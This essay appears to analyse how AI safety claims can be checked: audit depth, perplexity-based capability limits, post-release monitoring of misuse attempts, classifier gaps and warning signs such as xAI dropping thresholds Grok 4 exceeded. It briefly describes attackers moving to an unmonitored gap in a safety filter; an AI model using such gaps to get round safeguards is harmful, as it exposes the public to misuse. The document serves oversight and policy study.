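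Illinois will require audits from 2028, but how much an audit adds depends on what the auditor has to check. Suppose a developer reports three failures in 1,940 tests. An auditor who checks whether the developer followed its plan would confirm that it ran the planned number of tests and stopped when it had promised to. An auditor who checks the number itself would draw new requests, have experts grade a sample of the answers, and recalculate the failure rate. If the developer's grader had missed half of the harmful answers, only the second auditor would discover it.

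Federal law could replace some of these duties. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi discusses a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. Nathan Calvin acknowledged that the draft had good provisions, but objected that it would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a model.

### OpenAI's proposed limits on capability

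OpenAI's November proposal for shared capability limits would in effect require a company to have a safety case before a model passed each limit. But Infocom, a Greek trade publication, reports that OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

The limits would rely mainly on perplexity, together with other evaluations. A model predicts text in pieces called tokens, which may be words or parts of words. If a model gives a whole passage the probability P and divides it into N tokens, then

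perplexity = (1/P)^(1/N).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1 in 4 has a perplexity of 4. Perplexity falls as the model's predictions improve, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

Companies can't compare perplexity scores unless their models divide text into tokens in the same way. Suppose two models both give a passage a probability of 1 in 2²⁰⁰⁰. If one divides it into 1,000 tokens, its perplexity is 2² = 4. If the other divides it into 1,250 tokens, its perplexity is 2^1.6, or about 3.0. If companies had to demonstrate their safeguards when perplexity fell below 3.5, only the second company would have to do so, even though the models predict the passage equally well.

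Infocom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories. He also acknowledges that it doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, so a model could become more dangerous without passing a limit. OpenAI has published the perplexity of its successive models, but calculated the figures with internal code, and outsiders can't verify them.

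An independent body could solve part of this problem by keeping a secret collection of new texts, running every company's model on them, and measuring prediction per character instead of per token. This test would require much less access than METR needed for its investigation. The body could verify how well a model predicts text, but the companies would still have to show how that relates to danger.

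### Checking an estimate after release

Once people are using a model, a developer can compare its estimate with what happens. For rare catastrophes, a good record proves very little. Suppose that before release, an observer thinks a yearly risk of 1 in 100 and one of 1 in 10,000 are equally likely to be correct. The observer should then revise this view as follows:

| What happens | Chance that 1 in 100 is the correct estimate |
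|---|---|
| Before release | 50 percent |
| Ten years without an attack | 47.5 percent |
| Fifty years without an attack | 38 percent |
| An attack in the first year | 99 percent |

A single attack almost settles the matter, provided investigators can show that the model made it possible.

Smaller events provide evidence much sooner. In the earlier risk model, 20 groups each made an average of 0.1 attempts a year, or two in total. If a monitor detects 90 percent of attempts, the developer should expect 1.8 detections a year. Suppose the developer confirms nine in the first year. If the estimate of two attempts a year were right, the chance of nine or more would be about 1 in 9,000. The true number of attempts is probably closer to ten a year, which would make the risk about five times the original estimate if the other factors stayed the same.

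The developer has to decide which accounts represent real attempts, because students and novelists also ask about pathogens. Detecting nothing in a year is harder to interpret, because there would be a 17 percent chance of that even if the estimate were right, and the monitor might also be failing.

Failures of this kind can last a long time. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. It then revised its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Even a small gap can matter. Suppose a filter reduces risk by a factor of 100 but doesn't cover 5 percent of attackers' conversations. The remaining risk is

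0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595

of the original, a reduction by a factor of only 17. If attackers discover the gap and move to it, the filter gives almost no protection.

Anthropic's policy requires its risk reports to describe where its safeguards differed from earlier descriptions and what this meant for the risk. The reports must also use new information to reconsider some earlier decisions to use models internally. These checks would be stronger if the company published predictions before release. For example, it could state how many serious jailbreaks it expected to find in six months and how many would make it raise its risk estimate.

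### Signs of an unreliable number

A reader without access to internal data can still compare successive reports. One warning sign is a metric that changes at the same time as the result improves. The change may be justified, as when a better rubric lowered Anthropic's uplift figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the company should report results on both the old and new metrics for at least one model, so readers can separate the effect of the change from a real improvement.

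A percentage reduction can also stay the same while the baseline risk changes. Suppose safeguards reduce one model's added risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The next model is more capable, and its safeguards reduce the risk from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000. The developer can truthfully report a 99 percent reduction both times, although the remaining risk is ten times higher for the second model.

A company also gives readers reason for suspicion when it keeps a conclusion after losing the evidence for it, or never revises an estimate. Anthropic's revision after it found the classifier gap is a better sign than an unchanged rating would have been, because the company disclosed a mistake that made its safeguards look worse.

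The clearest warning is when a developer removes a limit after a model exceeds it. Stelling and colleagues describe an early example at xAI, before the company adopted the two limits it later dropped. A draft of its framework included specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cyberattack tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. The final framework, published in August, did not include those thresholds.
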